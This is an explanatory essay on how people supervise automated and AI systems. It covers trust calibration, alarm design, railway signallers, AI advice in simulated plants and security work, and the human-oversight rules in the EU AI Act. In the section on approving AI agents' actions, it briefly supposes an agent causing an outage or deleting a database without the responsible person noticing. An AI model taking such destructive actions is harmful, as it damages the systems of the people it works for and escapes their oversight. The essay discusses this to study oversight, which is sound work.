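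When supervisors intervene, they depend on what the displays show. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open while an indicator showed it closed, and no instrument showed how much water covered the reactor core. The operators thought the system might overfill, so they cut the emergency water supply, and the core overheated. According to McLeod, the plant would have shut down safely if they had done nothing.

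### When operators take over by hand

John Lee, supervised by Neville Moray, ran four experiments on how people choose between automatic and manual control of a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), his dissertation, reports all four, and he and Moray published papers on the work in 1992 and 1994. Participants could switch each of three controllers between automatic and manual. Lee asked them to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

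Faults in the plant lowered trust over several trials, whether the faults were brief or lasting, so trust depended on the controller's recent history as well as its current performance. Trust and self-confidence together predicted when people used the automatic controllers. In the second experiment, a statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's general leaning towards or against automation accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in use. Balfe and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that people who are more confident in themselves than in the automation tend to do the task by hand.

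A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *U* be the share of time that an operator leaves a controller on automatic, and let the operator rate trust (*T*) and self-confidence (*C*) out of ten:

*U* now = 0.6 × *U* on the previous trial + 0.05 × (*T* − *C*) + 0.2

The first term represents habit, and the 0.2 represents the operator's general leaning towards automation. Suppose that a fault on trial 1 halves the operator's trust, which then recovers by one point a trial:

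| Trial | Trust | Self-confidence | Time on automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 55% |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 48% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 49% |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 63% |

The operator uses the controller least on trial 2, after trust has begun to recover, and still uses it less than before the fault once trust is fully restored. With the same fault and the same loss of trust, an operator whose self-confidence was only 4 would have left the controller on automatic all the time before the fault and 80% of the time on trial 1.

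Operators' self-confidence needs to match their ability, just as their trust needs to match what the machine can do. Operators who have lost their manual skill without realising it may take over from a controller that is still doing better than they would. Those who know they are out of practice may leave a failing controller running, and so get even less practice. Operators in the pasteurisation research also used unreliable automation during faults when they could not manage the plant by hand.

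Lee found in the fourth experiment that operators watch a controller more closely when they distrust it. Muir and Moray (1996) likewise found that people monitored automation less the more they trusted it, which may help explain complacency. They also found that people used the automation they trusted and rejected what they distrusted.

Trust seems to affect reliance on colleagues much as it affects reliance on automation. In a simulated process-control task, *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) found that trust influenced whether people handed over a task to a human partner, as it did with automation, but the effect was weaker with the human partner.

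### What trust rests on

According to Lee and See, trust in automation depends on its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Chancey and Handley asked about all three. A signaller might trust a route-setting program because it rarely delays trains, because its rules for late trains make sense, or because its designers built it for the kind of line the signaller controls.

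People base trust partly on reasoning about evidence, but also on analogy and feeling. An operator may trust a controller because a respected colleague does, or distrust it after one frightening night. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully and procedures do not cover the situation. The supervisor Bainbridge describes faces roughly these conditions.

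In Lee and See's model, trust affects whether people rely on automation, and relying on it affects what they learn about it. This loop can keep a mistaken attitude going, since operators who switch off a new controller after a bad first week will not see it improve. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the benefits. They also cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

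### Signallers at work

Balfe and colleagues observed British signallers working with Automatic Route Setting (ARS) on the job. They made 24 observations of 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. Each observation lasted from 4:30 to 6 p.m., and the researcher recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing.

Signallers spent an average of 48% of their time only monitoring and 9% intervening, mostly by setting routes themselves. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%. They spent 22% on activities unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea, and most of the rest on planning and communication. The longest anyone sat at the desk without doing any signalling work was 4 minutes 35 seconds, and nobody left it for more than 2 minutes 55 seconds.

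These signallers' job differed somewhat from the one Bainbridge described, because they were getting regular practice. Each intervention with the trackerball took about eight seconds, so 9% of 90 minutes is around 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. They also varied how closely they watched, sitting forward when they expected to step in and leaning back when they did not, which may be how they avoided the half-hour limit on attention. But late afternoon is a busy time on a railway, and a night shift with few trains might be much closer to Bainbridge's account.

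After each observation, signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements about ARS. Their overall trust in it was neutral. They all agreed that it performed well when trains were running normally, and strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption, when signallers have the most to do. Most thought it less competent than themselves. One signaller chose not to use it, but the rest let it run, so they seem to have trusted it in some conditions but not others.

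Balfe and colleagues compared the signallers who intervened least at each workstation with those who intervened most. Those who intervened less reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions, and they were less likely to call it unpredictable. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. The researchers conclude that, in real safety-critical work, understanding may matter more to trust than the reliability and competence that laboratory studies emphasise.

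In Lee and See's terms, process mattered much more than performance, but the study's design may explain much of this. Experimenters deliberately give people automation of different reliability, so reliability explains much of the difference between people in their experiments. The signallers all used the same system and agreed about how well it ran in normal conditions, so its competence could hardly explain why some intervened more than others. Its competence could still be the main reason signallers as a group leave ARS switched on.

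The sample was also very small, with eight people who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, the researchers made 57 comparisons and would expect about three to look significant by chance. They found nine, so chance probably doesn't account for all of them, but any single one could be a fluke.

The study also doesn't show that understanding ARS leads signallers to intervene less, because those who have just spent an hour and a half correcting it may be more inclined to call it unpredictable. Intervention may not be a stable personal habit either. The researchers observed one signaller twice at the same workstation, and the signaller intervened at very different rates, although trains were reportedly running smoothly both times. The study did not compare the resulting delays, so it can't show whether the signallers who intervened less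 were right to do so.

### Does more automation cost operators their awareness?

If supervisors understand a process less well when a machine does the work, their understanding should decline further as the machine does more. Researchers call how much the machine does the degree of automation, which rises as a system goes from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They expect more automation to make work easier and better while the system works, but to leave people worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

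Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that as the degree of automation rose, people did better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but coped worse with failures and had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the system was doing. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 after a failure.

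The losses seemed greatest when the automation went from informing people to choosing the action. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because people who choose the action themselves have to keep thinking about the process. But only two of the studies that compared both kinds of system measured how people coped with a breakdown, and most of the 18 studies used students as participants.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the effect with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, but workload and the crews' handling of failures did not change.

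Wickens and colleagues raise several objections to the experiment. The failure it tested was a plant valve that did not close, while the computer support kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the support itself, and working support might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness test asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, and it did not measure routine performance. Operators also reported more difficulty staying in touch with the process as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

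The first objection is the strongest because it means the two sides were largely studying different events. In the San Pedro Bay spill, the leak detector worked and the pipe failed. A crew in that position may benefit from more automation, but a crew whose detector has stopped working needs knowledge it may have lost through automation. Neither the meta-analysis nor the nuclear experiment shows how often a plant will face each kind of event.

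Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe three other simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect awareness, workload or the handling of failures, but most participants were engineers working alone. In another, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The expected loss of performance did not appear, though the study did not compare different degrees of automation. In the third, the researchers tried to score the level of automation in six realistic scenarios by counting the active automatic devices and how long each was active, but they could justify almost any ranking depending on the formula they used.

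That last result is a problem for both sides, because a rule about the effects of more automation is hard to test or apply if nobody can say which of two real shifts is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a reply to another researcher, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experiments on simple tasks may not predict what happens in a power plant. But even in a plant with thousands of automatic devices, researchers can compare two versions of a single function, such as a procedure display that recommends the next step and one that also carries it out.

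More automation can still be safer overall, even if the lumberjack effect is real. If it prevents one unit of harm in every normal hour and adds 200 units in every hour when it fails, it reduces total harm as long as it fails in fewer than one hour in 201. In practice, this comparison is hard to make because designers can measure the benefit every day but may wait years to learn how much harm a failure does.

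### Advice on a ship's bridge

Ships' officers now face the change that signallers and plant operators went through decades ago. Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed nautical students and professional seafarers about an AI assistant that advises on avoiding collisions, in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents read about a simple and a crowded traffic situation, then saw the assistant's advice with a short explanation.

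Participants trusted the assistant cautiously. They mostly disagreed that it was deceptive or unreliable but were neutral about positive statements. Trust did not differ measurably between the simple and the crowded situation, or by age or experience at sea. In their comments, participants worried that faulty sensors or jammed satellite signals would cause the assistant to make mistakes. They also feared that officers would stop thinking for themselves and that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic, as Bainbridge warned of later generations of operators.

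Participants generally said that the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. Their own decisions mostly matched the expected ones, and the researchers had made the assistant's advice correct in both situations, so there was little for them to change. Steady trust was a reasonable response to correct advice, but the survey can't show whether officers would notice bad advice.

### First impressions in security work

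Security analysts, who watch company networks for intrusions, work through long queues of alerts that an AI system has often already ranked. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants sorted simulated alerts with such a system, which was sometimes wrong. Some accepted its recommendations more and more quickly. Others became sceptical after an early misleading recommendation and kept checking and overriding the system even when it was right.

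Malamas and Koutras say that trust can become "locked in" after early experience, but Lee found that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials. This may be because Lee's operators could see whether the plant was running well, while analysts may not learn whether an alert they dismissed was real. Without that feedback, they have little reason to revise a first impression.

The evidence for the lock-in is weak, though. Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part, and not all of them were professional analysts. They also state that every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, which seems to conflict with a comparison between people who met errors early and people who did not. Perhaps the groups differed in whether they noticed the early errors. If so, the sceptics may have been more careful from the start, and their later checking would not show that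 the errors had changed them.

Participants, including some who had been sceptical, were also more likely to accept advice in definite language than advice with qualifications. A designer can therefore raise an operator's trust by rewording a message, without making the system right more often.

### Approving what an AI system does

Some companies let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, change software or databases once a person has approved each action. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks this arrangement works badly. He told The Register, a technology news site, that people who have to approve such actions repeatedly will do a good job at first, then an "okay" job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). Brandwine compares them with hospital staff who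 stop responding to monitors that beep for no reason.

Brandwine relies on experience and an analogy, and Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and would benefit if customers stopped reviewing every action. But approving an agent's actions does combine the features that Bainbridge warned about. The approver watches for rare errors, takes responsibility for someone else's decisions and gets little practice at making them. A signaller's intervention shows that somebody was thinking, because signallers step in only when they have a reason to, but an approver clicks the same button whether or not they have read the request. Bainbridge's operators could similarly fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

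This makes poor approval hard to detect. Suppose an agent asks for 10,000 approvals in a month, and 40 of the actions would do damage. A careful approver who catches 90% of the harmful actions rejects 36 requests and lets four damaging ones through, while a careless approver who catches 30% rejects 12 and lets 28 through. Both approve more than 99.6% of requests, so a manager who doesn't know how many were harmful can't tell from the totals which approver is careful.

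Amazon instead makes people responsible for everything their agents do, whether or not they approved each step. The company limits what each agent can reach, adds automatic checks and records every action under the agent's own identity. Brandwine says that if his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible.

Responsibility may make people more careful about which tasks they hand over, but it doesn't enable them to catch errors, and it did not measurably help the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study. An engineer responsible for the work an agent does overnight also knows less about what is happening than Bainbridge's plant operator, who was at least in the control room.

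McLeod regards the balance of authority between people and machines as one of the basic problems of supervision. In 2025, Wimbledon gave an automatic system full authority over line calls for the first time. In a fourth-round match, Sonay Kartal hit a ball that was clearly out, and the system did not call it. Everyone could see the error, but officials had been told to leave the calls to the machine. An AI agent's mistake may be much harder to see, and the person responsible may learn of it only after, for example, the agent has deleted a database.

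## What helps operators trust a system as much as it deserves?

A manager who only counts approvals can't tell who checks an AI agent's requests and who approves them without checking. Any attempt to improve operators' trust faces the same problem. A better alarm display, an explanation or a training course helps only if operators go along with the system more often when it is right, or less often when it is wrong.

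### Measuring whether trust fits the system

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. How often people agree with the AI measures neither, since someone can do well by accepting all of an accurate system's advice without judging any of it.

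For a control room, the definition gives two separate rates:

wrong acceptance rate = wrong decisions accepted ÷ all wrong decisions

wrong rejection rate = correct decisions rejected ÷ all correct decisions

In an invented example, three operators each receive 1,000 decisions from a system that is right 900 times.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions accepted | 880 | 810 | 900 |
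| Correct decisions rejected | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions rejected | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong acceptance rate | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong rejection rate | 2% | 10% | 0% |

Operators A and B override the system equally often, but A mostly overrides wrong decisions, while B rejects one decision in ten whether it is right or wrong. Over 1,000 decisions, B ends up with the right result 820 times, and C, who accepts everything, 900 times. But B does less damage than C if following a wrong decision does more than nine times as much harm as a needless override. An organisation therefore needs to know how often operators override right decisions and how often they override wrong ones, and to estimate how much harm each kind of error does.

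A questionnaire would not reveal any of this, because B could honestly report moderate trust in the system. Yet questionnaires are still the usual method. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examines 25 recent studies in detail. Twelve dealt with trust, typically by asking people to rate it or by interviewing them, and only 11 of the 25 involved users in evaluating the system.

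Measuring the two rates on a working system is slow because errors are rare. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator has to handle about 20,000 decisions to see 20 wrong ones. A simulator can present 20 staged errors in a few sessions, but that is too few to measure one person's rate precisely. If an operator actually accepts 30% of wrong decisions, the measured rate could easily fall anywhere between 10% and 50%. Staged errors are also much more frequent than real ones, so operators will probably be more alert than usual and do better than they would at work. Simulator tests are more useful for comparing two displays or two kinds of training across a whole team than for grading one person.

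### Fewer alarms

Two documents set the usual targets for how many alarms an operator in a process plant should receive. EEMUA 191 is a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) brings their targets together, including these:

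| Measure for one operator's desk | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a long time, such as a day | Under 5 | More than 20 |

The average of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess the situation, act and see the process start to recover. The limit of ten alarms in ten minutes during an upset has some support from observation. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an analysis of video recordings of simulator training, in which operators took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. If operators should be busy for no more than 80% of the time, each alarm needs 49 ÷ 0.8 = 61 seconds, which allows about ten alarms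 in ten minutes. EEMUA had published its limit before this analysis, so the limit was not based on it.

Later experiments suggest that operators can handle more alarms. According to *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, researchers at Louisiana State University first tested students on a pipeline simulator. The students responded just as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one, but more slowly at 20. The researchers then gave working refinery operators and pipeline controllers between 15 and 30 alarms every ten minutes for an hour. These participants took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, when a queue began to form because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes. But they had nothing else to do, whereas an operator during a real upset is also on the telephone and adjusting the plant.

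Few plants meet the target for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 operators' desks, mostly in North America. The desks averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and about a third met the target of less than one. Every desk had at least one ten-minute period with ten or more alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. The true figures were probably worse, since companies had more records for their better desks.

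These targets limit an operator's workload, but a plant could meet all of them with alarms that are nearly always false. The leak alarms in San Pedro Bay came only about 0.1 times per ten minutes. The London electrical control room averaged about 0.2 alarms per ten minutes, and its operators still found fault with the information in every unexpected alarm. Nixon and Johnson, human factors inspectors at HSE, warn that alarm metrics taken alone may hide operators' actual workload, and they want operators to help interpret the metrics.

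*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2022) reports a trial that tested the effect of a large cut in alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes the method. Eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant each handled four simulated failures of a refrigeration compressor. While isolating the plant, they had to find a valve that had stayed open although their display showed it as closed. In two of the scenarios, the failure produced about 250 alarms. In the other two, a system that adjusted the alarms to the state of the plant reduced them to about five.

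Operators reported much less workload with five alarms than with 250, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas before they found the failed valve. An automatic shutdown sequence, which cut their control actions from about 120 to eight, reduced both the workload and the amount of gas burned. The operators knew in advance that a valve would fail, so they may have looked for it regardless of the alarms. An operator who does not expect a second fault could benefit more from a short alarm list, or could miss the fault entirely.

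### Alarms that show how urgent or how likely a fault is

Cutting alarms further eventually means removing useful ones, so designers also sort them, most commonly by priority. Priority reflects how serious the fault would be and how quickly the operator has to act. The guidance recommends making about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If many more are high, either the plant is very dangerous or somebody has assigned the priorities badly.

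In the Louisiana experiments, grouping alarms by priority helped the students respond faster at 20 alarms in ten minutes. The professionals gained less, although 80% preferred the grouping. The students had equal numbers of high, medium and low alarms, while the professionals had the recommended mix, so grouping may matter most when an operator faces many urgent alarms at once.

Priority does not tell the operator whether the alarm is true. A graded alarm does this by having more than one level, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. The 99% leak detector, whose alarms are true 9% of the time, can serve as an example. Suppose that its designers keep the present threshold for amber and add a higher one for red, which only 0.1% of healthy checks exceed. In 100,000 checks, the 1,098 alarms divide like this:

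| Level | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Amber | 5 | 899 | 0.6% |

With more than one kind of alarm, the operator knows where to look first, even though the sensor is the same and the detector still catches 99 leaks. An operator with time for only 194 checks could check every red alarm and find 94 leaks. With a single kind of alarm, checking 194 alarms at random would find about 17.

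Five leaks remain among the amber alarms, which operators may learn to ignore altogether. If nobody can check an alarm and a leak would cost more than about 180 times as much as a shutdown, shutting down is the better choice even at amber. Operators therefore need to know how much a leak would cost compared with a shutdown, as well as how likely a leak is.

The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In a simplified process-control simulation, undergraduates performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones and also trusted them more. Higher trust alone could mean only that people liked the third state, so the performance gain is better evidence that it was useful. The study tested only students and two levels of fault complexity. Warnings that predict an alarm seem to have a narrower benefit. In a separate process-monitoring simulation, they led people to a diagnosis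 sooner but did not make it more accurate.

A graded display can also mislead if the cut-off for acting is wrong. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) considers security analysts who see an estimated probability with each alert. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless investigation, the cost rule for alarms gives a cut-off of 9%. An analyst who waits for 70% because it sounds convincing will miss many attacks. In the paper's simulation, adjusting the probabilities to match real frequencies and using the 9% cut-off greatly reduced the total cost.

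No people took part, though. The researchers programmed the simulated analyst with the misleading display to investigate only alerts above 70%, so the extra missed attacks result from that rule and don't show how real analysts behave. The researchers also proposed a safeguard that would send uncertain alerts for investigation even if they fell below the cut-off. But they defined uncertain as a probability between 45% and 55%, which is above the 9% cut-off, so the safeguard could never have made a difference at these costs.

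### AI advice in a simulated plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed recent test of several remedies together, using a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided 92 people into four groups of 23. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. One group had unranked alarms and paper procedures. A second had alarms coloured by priority, a third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had these plus advice from an AI system.

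The advice came from two programs. One calculated which fault best explained the readings and which action had the best expected result. It gave a range for each setting, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The other, trained by trial and error, picked an exact value such as 5.6, which the system used only if it fell within the range. Participants saw the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps.

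Every participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and participants had to switch to a slow backup. The third caused an alarm flood. Participants could not repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the field could fix the fault.

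Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared the groups using simulator logs from 87 participants. Ranking the alarms made little difference in the first two scenarios, which had few alarms. In the third, the group with ranked alarms let the reactor overheat less often than the group without them. This is weak evidence for ranking alarms during floods, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups and would expect one or two to look significant by chance. Moving the procedures from paper to screen had no consistent effect.

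AI advice helped people react and recover the tank pressure sooner in the first two scenarios, and fewer alarms went off. The share of people who failed was no lower, because most participants in the on-screen group already succeeded at these tasks. In the third scenario, the only measurable benefit was that people acknowledged more alarms.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the third scenario, and the models disagree about which group did best:

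| Model | Unranked alarms | Ranked alarms | Ranked, procedures on screen | Ranked, on screen, AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The AI group was the most likely to succeed in one model but well behind the group with ranked alarms and paper in the other. With about 21 people in each group, neither ranking deserves much confidence, though the group with unranked alarms did worst in both.

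The evidence that AI advice reduces workload is also weaker than headline claims suggest. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2023) compares people working with and without the advice in the same simulated plant. The two groups' overall workload ratings did not differ measurably, although people with the advice felt less frustrated and tended to have a slightly lower heart rate. The abstract of the published version, by Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), reports that the advice reduced workload, with the trade-off that operators may become less aware of the plant as they depend too much on the advice.

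The researchers measured awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness, and the groups did not differ. During the scenarios, a researcher asked three questions and scored the answers from one to five, and the AI group scored lower. But that is poor evidence of lower awareness, because the groups did not get the same questions. People without the AI had to say which of two alarms to verify first and why, while people with it had to say what its advice was about.

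The trade-off is still plausible, since Bainbridge predicted it and research on degrees of automation gives it some support. But *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which evaluates the same kind of advice in a chemical control room, reports that awareness rose and perceived workload fell. A clearer test would ask both groups the same questions about the plant, such as what the tank pressure is and where it is heading.

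The experiment leaves out the most important case for trust, a plausible but mistaken recommendation. Its three scenarios mainly tested whether good advice helped. The only error the researchers describe is a wrong first diagnosis in the second scenario, which the system was designed to correct after ten seconds. They asked participants how much they trusted the AI, but they could not measure how often operators accept wrong advice with a system that is almost never wrong. A fourth scenario with a mistaken recommendation would have made that possible.

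### Explanations

An explanation might help operators reject bad advice by showing where the advice went wrong, or it might only make the advice more persuasive. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of remedy for over-reliance. One encourages people to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of how certain it is. The recent experiments support the first kind more strongly.

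In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice either as one combined recommendation or in separate parts, with or without a plain-language explanation. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the combined advice and by 3.8 points with the separate parts. The gain came from people accepting more of the correct advice. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance.

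If an AI system is right 95% of the time and operators reject a fifth of its correct advice, persuading them to accept more of it prevents many errors. But that doesn't help them catch the rare wrong recommendation, which may be the one that causes an accident.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises two other studies of advice from large language models. In a large controlled experiment, explanations alone led people to rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself. The other study had 400 people solve logic puzzles and estimate numbers from images, and tested three ways to make them more careful with the advice: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it.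 Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally without improving appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected more of the correct advice. In some conditions, participants grew more confident after relying on the AI when they should not have.

An explanation helps people reject wrong advice mainly when it contains something they can check and find false. Even then, an error in the explanation doesn't prove that the conclusion is wrong. In San Pedro Bay, the detector gave the wrong location for a real leak, which made the crew more certain that the alarm was false. They might not have drawn that conclusion if the display had separated the evidence for a leak (the difference between the oil going in and coming out) from the much less certain estimate of its location.

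Explanations of refusals may be even more valuable, though these experiments did not test them. At Bad Aibling, a message that a westbound train already had a route would have reminded the signaller of what he had forgotten, and he could have confirmed it on the panel. An interlocking can give such reasons with more certainty than an AI model, because it holds a signal at red when the equipment has registered a specific condition.

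### Training on failures

In Skitka's study, students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives but did not miss fewer events, so teaching people about the bias is only a partial remedy.

Practice with failures could help operators judge how far to trust a system. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment, participants caught far more automation failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant. Making a working leak detector less reliable to keep staff alert would be unsafe, but a simulator can vary reliability without that risk. The evidence for such training is indirect, because the participants experienced the failures during the task itself. A separate training session may have a weaker effect that fades over the following months.

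Ordinary performance is a poor guide to who needs such practice. In the Louisiana experiments, professionals and students did about equally well with ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast with 20 in the same time. In the formaldehyde plant, participants' ratings of their training and familiarity did not help predict who would fail. Most participants were students with similar backgrounds, so this doesn't show that training is useless.

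Operators also need practice in working out whether the alarm system is at fault. The San Pedro Bay controllers tried to do this all night without training. A useful drill would present the same leak alarm several times, sometimes caused by water in the line and sometimes by a leak, and ask the trainee to find evidence that tells the two apart. On that pipeline, the evidence came from comparing meter readings by hand, which the controllers began only after about eight hours.

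The drill should also include checks that fail, like the boat crew's search in the dark. Suppose that a crew would spot a real slick half the time, and that a controller is 90% sure of a leak before the search. If the crew finds nothing, the chance of a leak is still

(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.82.

Trainees who have worked through a few such cases may be less ready to treat an empty search as proof that there is no leak. The mix of real and false alarms also matters. If every simulated alarm is a real leak, trainees will learn to shut down each time, which may be the right policy for a pipeline but teaches them nothing about diagnosis. If most are false, the drill will reinforce the habit of dismissing alarms, which it was meant to correct.

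### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include remote biometric identification and safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An alarm with a fixed threshold, or an interlocking that follows rules written entirely by engineers, would normally fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

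Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification. Companies therefore need to check the date in the current text.

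Most of the list in Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, which is easier to provide than good judgement. An operator may have a stop button, know about automation bias and still accept 60% of the wrong advice. Skitka's results suggest that awareness would reduce errors but not come close to eliminating them. A company could show that its oversight works by reporting how often operators wrongly accept or wrongly reject the system's advice in a realistic test, but Article 14 does not explicitly require this.

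The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for people on a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only confirms travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most important uses.

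How much a second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If an organisation acted only when two people both accepted a match, and each performed like the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' experiment who saw a "same person" label, the results would be roughly these:

| | One person | Two, with unrelated errors | Two, with errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches confirmed | 25% | 6% | 16% |
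| True matches confirmed | 72% | 52% | 62% |

Having a second person check each match reduces wrong stops, but it also lets more wanted people go. It helps much less if both people make the same mistakes, which they probably would, since they see the same machine verdict and the same pair of faces. Strict matching thresholds make this worse because the false matches that remain are mostly close lookalikes.

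Other evidence gives little reason to think that adding a second person helps if that person does not check independently. Skitka's pairs did no better than students working alone, and at Bruchköbel and Edmonton a colleague's mistaken account contributed to the wrong decision. The most valuable part of the rule is therefore the Act's requirement that the two people verify the match separately. An agency could test this requirement by giving both officers staged mismatches, hiding the machine's result from one of them, and recording each answer before they talk.
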